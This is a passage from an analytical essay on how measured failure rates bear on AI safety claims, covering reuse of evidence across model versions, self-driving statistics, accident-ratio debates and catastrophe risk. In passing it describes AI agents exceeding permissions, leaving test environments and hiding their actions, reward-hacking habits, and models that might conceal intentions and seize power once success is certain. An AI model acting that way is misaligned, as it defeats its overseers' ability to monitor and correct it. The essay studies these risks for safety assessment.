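Counting generations also leaves the failure rate uncertain, because the result depends on which model the attack counts against. METR names two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal OpenAI model. If the attack counts as a failure of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the ten OpenAI generations has failed, and the upper bound on the next generation's chance of failure rises from 26% to 39%. If it counts only against the internal model, the ten released generations still have no failures of this kind, though most of them probably couldn't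 have carried out such an attack.

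## Carrying evidence from one version to the next

A new model has no record of its own at release, and it may be retired before its record is long enough to bound the rate of a rare failure. Claims about such failures therefore have to rely on evidence from earlier versions.

Relying on evidence from an earlier version can go badly wrong. The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that had been in service for decades, and one of the new parts caused both crashes.

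### What has to stay the same

A failure rate measured on the old version also applies to the new one if the system fails as often on each kind of input, each kind of input is as common, and the definition of a failure is the same. For an upper bound on that rate to carry over, the new version only has to be no worse than the old one in the conditions it will meet.

Regulators have long accepted arguments of this form. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of American medical device rules, which let a manufacturer show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. They object that such rules don't specify how much weight to give a belief in equivalence. In practice, assessors either reuse the whole old record or discard it.

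Engineers can plan an adequate change but implement or deploy it incorrectly, so Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate the claim that the change is adequate from the claim that it was implemented and deployed correctly. OpenAI ran into this problem when it replayed conversations, apparently because its test software differed from what ChatGPT's users get.

The old record must also be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log doesn't distinguish these failures, even someone trying to use it cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims.

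### The RAND calculation

Self-driving cars fall between aircraft and language models. Their developers often change the software, but it is easy to count miles and notice serious crashes.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. They started from the 32,719 road deaths in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

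Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injury rates are much easier to test. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate is below the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

These figures assume that the car never changes. Strictly, a company that updates its software after 200 million miles would have to start again.

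### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reanalysed the problem using conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, and a prior chosen for convenience can imply beliefs that nobody holds, as with the contrast agent. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a belief that she can defend. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test, so any of the others would give at least as much.

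In their example, the claim is that the car's death rate per mile is no higher than human drivers' rate, $p=1.09\times10^{-8}$. The developers aimed for a car 100 times safer, at $\varepsilon=1.09\times10^{-10}$. Before any road test, the assessor is 90% confident ($\theta=0.9$) that the developers succeeded. This confidence might come from simulations, or from checks on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop.

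The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at $\varepsilon$, the worst rate that still counts as success. It puts the other 10% just above $p$. A much more dangerous car would soon reveal itself, so a car that barely misses the claim is the hardest to rule out. After $n$ miles without a death, the guaranteed confidence is

$$C=\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

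Setting $C$ to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

For $\theta=0.9$, the logarithm is 0.747 and the formula gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. The table includes results for other starting beliefs. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10% and 90%, and the rest follow from the formula.

| Belief before testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
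|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs almost the same distance as RAND calculated, and one who starts with 95% needs no road test. The reduction in distance comes entirely from the prior belief, so the argument is only as strong as the reasons for that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, later proved sound. That is reasonable for a simple backup system, but it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement for a large machine-learning system.

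A single death makes the assessor's beliefs matter even more. By their formula, the assessor who needed 69 million miles would then need about 1.6 billion. The least favourable prior moves the 90% to the lowest rate she considers possible, one death per million billion miles, at which a death is almost impossible. If she had set that floor a thousand times higher, she would need about 0.9 billion miles. An earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), notes that a death could also force a redesign, which might make the old data obsolete.

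The least favourable prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound doesn't give the highest expected number of deaths, so using it to estimate deaths produces an optimistic answer. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst case for the probability that software will run without failure for a given future period. That probability may be a suitable measure for a model that will be in service for only a year.

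### When version B replaces version A

Suppose version A of the car has driven $n_A=69$ million miles without a death, and the company replaces it with version B. The assessor has confidence $\phi$ that B is no worse than A, but no separate belief that B meets the developers' goal. The least favourable prior now has three possibilities.

| Possibility | Weight | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
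| Both versions meet the goal | $\phi+\theta-1$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Both just miss the claim | $1-\theta$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| A is almost perfect, and B just misses the claim | $1-\phi$ | almost 0 | $p$ |

After B has driven $n_B$ miles without a death, the guaranteed confidence in B is

$$C=\frac{(\phi+\theta-1)e^{-\varepsilon(n_A+n_B)}}{(\phi+\theta-1)e^{-\varepsilon(n_A+n_B)}+(1-\theta)e^{-p(n_A+n_B)}+(1-\phi)e^{-pn_B}}$$

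The last term in the denominator covers the case where A was excellent and the update spoiled it. A's miles don't reduce this term, so only B's own miles can rule that case out.

| Belief that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death that B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 72 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles, more than a quarter of A's record. At 80%, B needs 177 million miles, more than twice as many as A did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor started with a strong belief about A and has only a weaker, indirect one about B. The 177 million miles is still less than the 275 million she would need with no prior beliefs. (The paper gives about 170 million for the 80% case and describes it as showing that the car is 100 times safer than humans, but the bound it uses is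 the human rate itself.)

A longer record for A hardly helps, because at 80% B always needs at least 160 million miles. If A had driven 10 billion miles without a death, B would need about 258 million miles, because that record makes it more likely that A was almost flawless and B is not.

On release day, $n_B$ is zero. However long A's record is, the guaranteed confidence in B then stays below

$$1-\frac{1-\phi}{\theta}$$

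When $\theta$ is 90%, the limit is 98.9% if $\phi$ is 99% and 77.8% if $\phi$ is 80%, no matter how many more trials of the old version are run.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. They start with 80% confidence that the car meets its goal in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. Given these starting beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. The car stays the same in their example, and they leave software updates for future work.

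### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, ten years after the RAND report, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance the report called for. The crash counts below come from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The middle column shows how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

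| Outcome | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

With three crashes, the 95% interval for the last reduction is about 85% to 99%, if we treat the human figure as exact. Chance can't explain a difference that large. A peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The newer figures use the same method, but Waymo calculates them itself.

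Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% at 220 million. At the current human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, both percentages correspond to about three crashes. The cars probably added miles without adding serious crashes, which is good news but weak evidence that the software is still improving. The latest count could also rise, because Waymo needs police reports to classify these crashes and leaves a case as "unknown" until it has one.

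Waymo still hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. At RAND's rate for human drivers, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had none, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, no lower than the human rate. If one of the three serious crashes was fatal, the bound would be 1.7. This comparison is rough because RAND's national rate counts people killed on all kinds of roads, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes on city streets.

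The fall in injuries doesn't imply an equal fall in deaths. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, so the effect on deaths depends on which types of crash kill people. Waymo also simulated its software in fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but simulating crashes that humans had can't measure deaths from mistakes that only software would make.

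Waymo pools the miles of all its software and hardware versions, so its published rates are averages over many versions. It argues that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the record would make the results less precise. It relies on a separate safety review to approve each release. A release that stayed in service for eight weeks and drove 4 million miles a week would collect 32 million miles. If it had no serious crashes, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be less than half the human benchmark, but the upper bound on its death rate would be nearly nine times RAND's human rate. A single release can therefore drive enough miles to support a claim about serious injuries, but any claim about deaths has to include data from older versions.

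The average also applies only to similar roads. Analysts noted that the fleet drives only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snowfall.

### Borrowing for a language model

The same formulas work for language models. Suppose a company wants to show that its model fails on fewer than one answer in a million, and it is 90% confident that its old model's failure rate was 100 times lower than that limit. After about 755,000 checked answers without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the old model meets the limit. To be as confident in the new model, it needs another 206,000 failure-free answers from that model if it is 99% sure that the new model is no worse than the old one, or 1.9 million if it is 80% sure.

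At its 2025 volume, ChatGPT produced 1.9 million answers in just over a minute. For failures in common uses, OpenAI can therefore collect a new record if it can check the answers accurately enough. It depends on the previous version's record mainly when the use is rare, the harm appears late, or a decision is needed before the release.

How much evidence carries over to a new version depends on what changed. A release that keeps the old weights and alters only the standing instructions is the best candidate to be treated as a variant, although such changes may explain part of the weekly variation in OpenAI's failure rates. Further training of the same model is harder to judge because it can change more than the behavior it targets, as OpenAI found with the goblins. If a model is trained with new data and methods, having the same name and developer as the old one is a weak reason to expect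 the same rare failures.

A safety filter's record may not carry over to a new model, even if the filter itself is unchanged. Zhao and colleagues point out that a backup system's chance of success depends on which failures the main system sends it. A filter that stopped nearly all of an old model's dangerous answers might miss a new model's dangerous answers if they are worded differently.

Companies can also run both models on the same queries, which removes differences in what people ask. After several updates, comparing the newest model directly with the original is better than adding up the results for each update. If an assessor is 95% sure that each of ten updates did no harm, and the chances of harm are independent, she can be only about 60% sure that none of them did. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that modify themselves, finds that a direct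 comparison can give a substantially tighter bound, because it needs one margin of error instead of one for each update. Both methods require queries that could trigger the failure in question.

### How much a release can change

The best argument for using one version's rates to estimate the next version's is that many measured rates change little between versions. GPT-5.2's rates were typically about as good a forecast of GPT-5.4's as OpenAI's simulation was, and none of the 20 rates was off by much more than a factor of five.

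Seven of the eight rates listed earlier were higher in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2, so "no worse" is the wrong assumption for these models. A safer assumption is that the new model fails at most ten times as often as the old one. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of $30/n$ instead of $3/n$, so a claim of one failure per million takes 30 million checked answers from the old model instead of 3 million. A company with so much traffic may be able to check that many.

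The evidence for the margin is limited, however. Even if the 20 categories were independent and none showed a tenfold increase, the chance of one in the next category could still be as high as 14%. The categories all come from the same pair of models, so the true uncertainty is greater.

A safety margin that multiplies the old model's failure rate by ten also doesn't cover a kind of failure the old model never had, because the multiplied rate is still zero. Calculator hacking, for example, was a new kind of misconduct when it appeared in GPT-5.1.

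A long run of improvements doesn't remove this risk. Zhao and colleagues studied self-driving cars whose human supervisors had to take over less and less often. They warn that some updates may not be improvements, despite this trend. If the latest update raises the failure rate sharply, a forecast based on the trend will underestimate that rate until the next failure.

Ten generations without a serious flaw leave an upper bound of 26% on the chance of one in the next, which is far too high to support 99% confidence in a new release. Smaller updates are more numerous, and a company could count how many of those that passed its checks later turned out to be worse than the version they replaced. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates this share of "false improvements", but for small models that work on tables of data, not for language models. For a major release, most of the confidence would have to come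 from understanding what the training changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for arguing that an updated system is safe, but they don't provide the evidence that argument needs.

A company without this confidence can release the new model to a few users first and expand as evidence accumulates. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes this practice for self-driving cars under the name "confidence bootstrapping". One per cent of ChatGPT's 2025 traffic was 25 million messages a day, enough to reveal many failures that the old model didn't have. For a harm that takes nine months to appear, the company would have to keep the first group of users small for nine months, by which time it would probably have a newer model to release.

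## From measured failure rates to the risk of a catastrophe

Releasing a new model to a few users first is a small version of what OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases each system, learns from its failures and applies the lessons to the next one. The most ambitious claim for this approach is that gradual deployment will make even the most serious AI risks measurable, as decades of flying did for the risk of a crash.

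Airlines can calculate their rate of fatal accidents from past accidents. To estimate the rate of AI catastrophes without waiting for them to happen, researchers would have to use data on less harmful failures. This works only if ordinary use produces many failures, people notice them, the measured rates also apply to later models, and grave failures have the same causes as minor ones.

### The case for gradual deployment

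OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* comes close to this argument. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive suddenly. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". But it admits that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

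The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view for a different reason in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that an AI system, like other technologies, would have to "demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts" before organisations trusted it with consequential decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

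OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that supports this view. During limited use inside the company, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. It says the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That is fair, because the problems were found while only a few people were using the model. But tests designed around earlier failures did not predict what a model with a new ability would do.

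OpenAI claims that people can learn from small failures in time to prevent large ones, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor. They don't claim that today's failure rates give a probability of catastrophe. Their claim is easier to defend than that one, because engineers can correct a fault without knowing how often it would have killed someone.

ChatGPT's traffic certainly produces enough failures to measure a rate, but noticing them is harder. Graders make mistakes, and it can be hard to tell whether a product caused a harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that tracing harm to a product is fairly easy in transport and extremely hard in social media, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A failure rate measured on one model also applies only roughly to another, even a closely related one. Even if people noticed every failure and the rates never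 changed, those rates would not help predict catastrophes with different causes.

### Heinrich's triangle

Safety engineers have argued for decades about how to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from measured failure rates. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who studied the cost of industrial accidents, concluded that there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he based the ratio on work with about 1,500 organisations. Safety trainers still draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

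The triangle suggests that reducing the number of minor accidents will reduce severe injuries in proportion, a claim Manuele (2011) calls a myth. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) finds a similar pattern in European accident statistics, but the triangle's shape is not evidence for the claim, because it will appear wherever severe accidents are rarer than mild ones, whatever causes them.

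Suppose a factory has 290 minor injuries a year from trips and cuts, which never kill anyone. Electrical work causes another ten minor injuries and one death. The factory therefore has 300 minor injuries for one death, much as in a Heinrich triangle. If it halves the number of trips and cuts, minor injuries fall by 48% but deaths don't fall.

The factory should have studied the ten electrical injuries. According to a Campbell Institute white paper, summarised in Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality*, only some near misses could have led to a death or serious injury, and these have different root causes from the rest. Marriott, in *Triangular fallacy*, goes further and finds "few, if any, causal links between minor and major accidents". He argues that work on minor accidents does harm by drawing attention away from the dangerous ones.

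In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, one safety trainer defends Heinrich, saying that people take him too literally and forget his big picture. If the big picture is that people can learn from minor accidents, it is hard to disagree. But the triangle can be used to calculate the rate of severe accidents only when the accidents are all of one kind and the ratio of minor to severe ones stays the same.

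### Do minor airline incidents predict deaths?

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested the idea on airlines in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). They measured death risk, the probability that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. To calculate it, they added up the fraction of passengers killed in each accident and divided the total by the number of flights. They then compared death risk with the rate of nonfatal events at each major American airline from January 1990 to March 1996.

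| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

These correlations are negative, meaning that the airlines with more nonfatal events had slightly lower death risks. If nonfatal events were a good warning of fatal ones, the correlations would be positive. In earlier slides with the same figures, Barnett (1997) observed that removing minor events from the count made it a worse measure of death risk, the opposite of what one would expect.

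The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because there were few major airlines. If there were ten, the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.34 would run from about −0.80 to 0.37. The death risks also depended heavily on chance. USAir's death risk from 1987 to 1996 was about five times that of the other long-established national airlines, but in the previous decade it had been about a fifth of theirs. No indicator could have predicted such numbers well. The results give no support to using nonfatal accidents as a measure of risk, but they are too weak to show that such accidents are a sign of safety.

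The relationship between incident rates and death risk also changed over time. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major American airlines doubled, while passengers' death risk fell to a third. A forecast that assumed a fixed ratio between the two would have put the death risk six times too high. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, but the forecast would have been just as wrong.

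Barnett and Wang still want safety professionals to learn whatever they can from every incident. Investigating an incident can be useful even when counting it is not, as happened with the 737 MAX. The day before the Lion Air crash, a false sensor signal made MCAS push the same aircraft's nose down on another flight. The crew switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. That incident hardly changed the airline's statistics, but it had the same cause as the next day's crash.

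### What a count of minor failures adds

Let $r_M$ be the rate of some minor failure per agent run, $q$ the probability that one such failure grows into a catastrophe, and $r_D$ the rate of catastrophes that begin in any other way. The rate of catastrophes is then

$$r_C=r_M\,q+r_D$$

Suppose that agents exceed their permissions in 1,000 of a million runs, and that none of these cases leads to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, $q$ is at most 3/1,000. If there is no other route to a catastrophe, the upper bound on its rate is about

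$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{3}{1{,}000}=\frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The rule of three gives the same bound for a million runs without a catastrophe, even if nobody has counted the minor failures, because the 1,000 cases cancel out. Counting them can lower the bound only in combination with separate evidence about $q$. For example, engineers could stage 10,000 such cases on isolated computers. If the safeguards stopped every one, $q$ would be at most 3/10,000 and the bound would be ten times lower, provided that the staged cases resemble real ones.

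The ratio can also change, as it did for the airlines. It may well rise for AI agents as people give them longer tasks and access to more systems. If agents exceeded their permissions a tenth as often, but each case became 100 times as likely to lead to a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe from these cases would rise tenfold even though the measured failure rate fell.

### Minor versions of an AI catastrophe

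Minor failures are useful for estimating the risk of a catastrophe when they have the same cause and would have become catastrophic if a safeguard had failed or the agent had had more access. The table lists some candidates. Whether they share a cause with a catastrophe is a matter of judgement, because nobody has seen the catastrophes.

| Catastrophe | Likely minor version | Failure that probably has other causes |
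|---|---|---|
| Agents destroy data on millions of devices | An agent deletes one user's files | A model gets the date of a battle wrong |
| A model helps someone to make a biological weapon | A model gives part of a dangerous procedure and the safety filter misses it | A model writes forbidden sexual content |
| Agents escape their developer's control | An agent leaves its test environment or hides what it is doing | A model invents a quotation |

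By this standard, the attack on Hugging Face was a minor loss of control, although its effect on the company was not minor.

A harmless failure can still be informative. GPT-5.1's habit of mentioning goblins did not endanger anyone, but it came from a reward whose effects spread beyond the personality it was meant for, and a more dangerous habit could spread in the same way. An engineer who sorted failures only by harm would have put the goblins at the bottom of the triangle and might have ignored the cause.

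### Having only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that the worst catastrophe has no minor version that researchers could safely learn from. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into the time before AI systems could kill everyone and the time after. Researchers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. "We only get one shot", they write of any scheme for controlling such systems. Yudkowsky also wrote in a *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that after failing on the first try, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes".

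Their example is a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. Making him mock dictator of your town first is a poor test, because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job. This gives him a reason to behave well that will disappear when he commands the army.

If a model would seize power only when it was sure of succeeding, and no model so far has been in that position, a trillion harmless messages contain no relevant trials, so the rule of three gives no upper bound on the risk.

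In an online debate, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant answers that there will be many Bobs, and that they will do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, and perhaps run a town and a province before anyone lets them run a country. To surprise everyone at the end, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The participant expects increasingly large failures along the way.

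The rule of three shows how hard this perfect concealment would be. If a model had a million apparent opportunities to seize more power and took none of them, the upper bound on its rate of premature attempts would be three per million, and few models are that reliable at anything. But the million can include only opportunities that the model believed were real and in which people would have noticed an attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI that can be fooled by false opportunities is not the same as an AI that recognises real ones.

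Others reply that growing failures are already visible and that developers only patch them one at a time. If they are right, this is a serious problem for gradual deployment, because training that removes the failures people notice will leave the ones they tend to miss. The measured rate will then fall whether or not the model has become safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem to relying on Newton's physics for a spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light. Newton's laws had predicted thousands of results correctly, but they would fail at that speed, and one of the few warnings was a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. This is a good argument against trusting a long record of success. It also shows that a small failure can share its cause with a large one. Astronomers had noticed and measured the discrepancy, but nobody could explain it. Researchers could likewise notice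 and measure a strange but harmless failure of an AI model without being able to explain it.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether dangerous behaviour appears gradually as models become more capable, or only once a model can succeed at it. Failure rates from today's models can't settle this. A dangerous attempt by a model that was bound to fail would be strong evidence that the behaviour appears gradually, but the absence of such attempts fits both views.

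### Frequency and severity

The expected harm from a disaster depends on its severity as well as its frequency. In aviation, the number of people on board and near the crash roughly limits the number of deaths. Even so, severity can change a year's results more than frequency does. IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 2024 and eight in 2025, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. IATA's fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights.

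Multiplying these risks by the number of flights gives the equivalent of about two accidents with no survivors in 2024 and between six and seven in 2025. There were only slightly more accidents in 2025, but far fewer people survived them. The Air India crash alone accounted for 61% of the year's 429 deaths, including those on the ground.

The uncertainty can be much greater without such a limit. Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 failures of an AI system, with an average cost of $1,000. It knows their frequency to within about 2%. None was a disaster, so by the rule of three, disasters could make up as many as 3 in 10,000 failures. The highest expected cost per failure then depends almost entirely on what a disaster would cost.

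| Cost of a disaster | Highest expected cost per failure |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,030 |
| $10 million | $4,000 |
| $10 billion | $3 million |

In the first row, the record is enough to estimate the expected cost precisely. In the last row, the expected cost could be anywhere from $1,000 to $3 million, although the frequency is known equally well.

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few very large ones dominate the total. A common model is the power law, in which the probability that a loss exceeds $x$ is

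$$P(L>x)=\left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x_0$ is the smallest loss, and a lower $\alpha$ makes large losses more likely. The average loss is $\alpha x_0/(\alpha-1)$ if $\alpha$ is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With a smallest loss of $1,000 and an $\alpha$ of 1.1, half of all losses are below about $1,900, but the average is $11,000. An estimate of $\alpha$ from 100 losses has a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.3. The average loss is about $4,300 if $\alpha$ is 1.3, and infinite if it is 0.9. Real losses can't be infinite, so in the second case the average depends on the largest possible loss, which can't be determined from the 100 observed losses.

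There is too little data to say whether AI losses follow such a law. A bad chat answer usually harms one person or a few, so it is more like the first row of the table. The harm from a flaw in agents that manage millions of computers has no comparable limit. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider AI catastrophes unlikely, mention a scenario in which an agent that controls almost every consumer device destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They see such a concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident. Limiting what each agent can reach would reduce the largest possible loss even if the failure rate stayed the same.

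### When the calculation may be wrong

A company could try to avoid these problems by calculating the risk of a catastrophe from the reliability of its safeguards, much as aircraft manufacturers do. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very small result should not be taken at face value. Let $p$ be the calculated risk, $f$ the chance that the argument behind the calculation is flawed, and $c$ the probability of a catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then

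$$(1-f)\,p+f\,c$$

The calculation gives only $p$, the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose $p$ is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also one in 1,000. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the calculated risk. Making the calculation more precise would not help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

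A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise an MCAS failure was an error in the model, which checking the arithmetic would not have found.

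Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is one in a billion, an unknown flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher, because almost any other estimate is higher. They also reject the objection that this reasoning makes every safety argument hopeless, since a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong. This helps only if the arguments are independent, and two safety analyses by the same company may share mistakes, as separately written programs do.

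The weakest part of the formula is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. With the same one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, a value of one in a million for this probability gives a total risk of about two in a billion, and a value of one in ten gives one in 10,000. The formula shows that a calculated risk of one in a billion needs further support, but people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which number should replace it.

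Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to treating speculative risks as a separate category and then giving them low priority. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that AI models, unlike asteroids, change while researchers study them.

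Decisions about such risks can't always wait for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against its launch without large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that when a choice is unavoidable, we have to use expert judgements, even though they are imprecise and contested.

### What measured rates are still good for

Most decisions about AI don't concern catastrophes. When a model gives unsafe advice about self-harm or an agent deletes files, the failure harms a limited number of people, and the rate of such failures is a good basis for deciding whether to release the model or which fault to fix first. Ord and colleagues' correction makes almost no difference to these decisions. They note that allowing for possible flaws in an argument might change a risk estimate from 10% to 10.001%, and that an extra one-in-a-million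 chance of a house fire deserves less attention than the same chance of a billion deaths.

Measured rates can also show quickly that a system has become worse. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 68 failures, 23 before the change and 45 after it, by the same calculation as for a halving of the airline accident rate. Airlines would need more than three years of flights both before and after the change. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 ChatGPT answers, 2.3 million checked answers from each period would be enough, and ChatGPT produced that many in about 80 seconds in 2025. Because failure rates vary from week to week, OpenAI would have to compare several weeks to be sure that the change was lasting.

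A rise in a close precursor of a catastrophe is a reason to act even if nobody knows how often the precursor leads to one. If agents start to hide their actions twice as often, the risk from hidden actions doubles unless each case has become less dangerous. A fall in the measured rate is weaker evidence that the risk has changed, because each case may have become more dangerous or the agents may be hiding their actions better.

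The limits of measured failure rates affect who should bear the burden of proof before a release. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's safety post for leaning towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Failure rates could provide such evidence for common harms. But for a catastrophe that has never happened, the rates could stay low until it happened, so a rule that blocks releases only when there is proof of danger would allow the model to be released.
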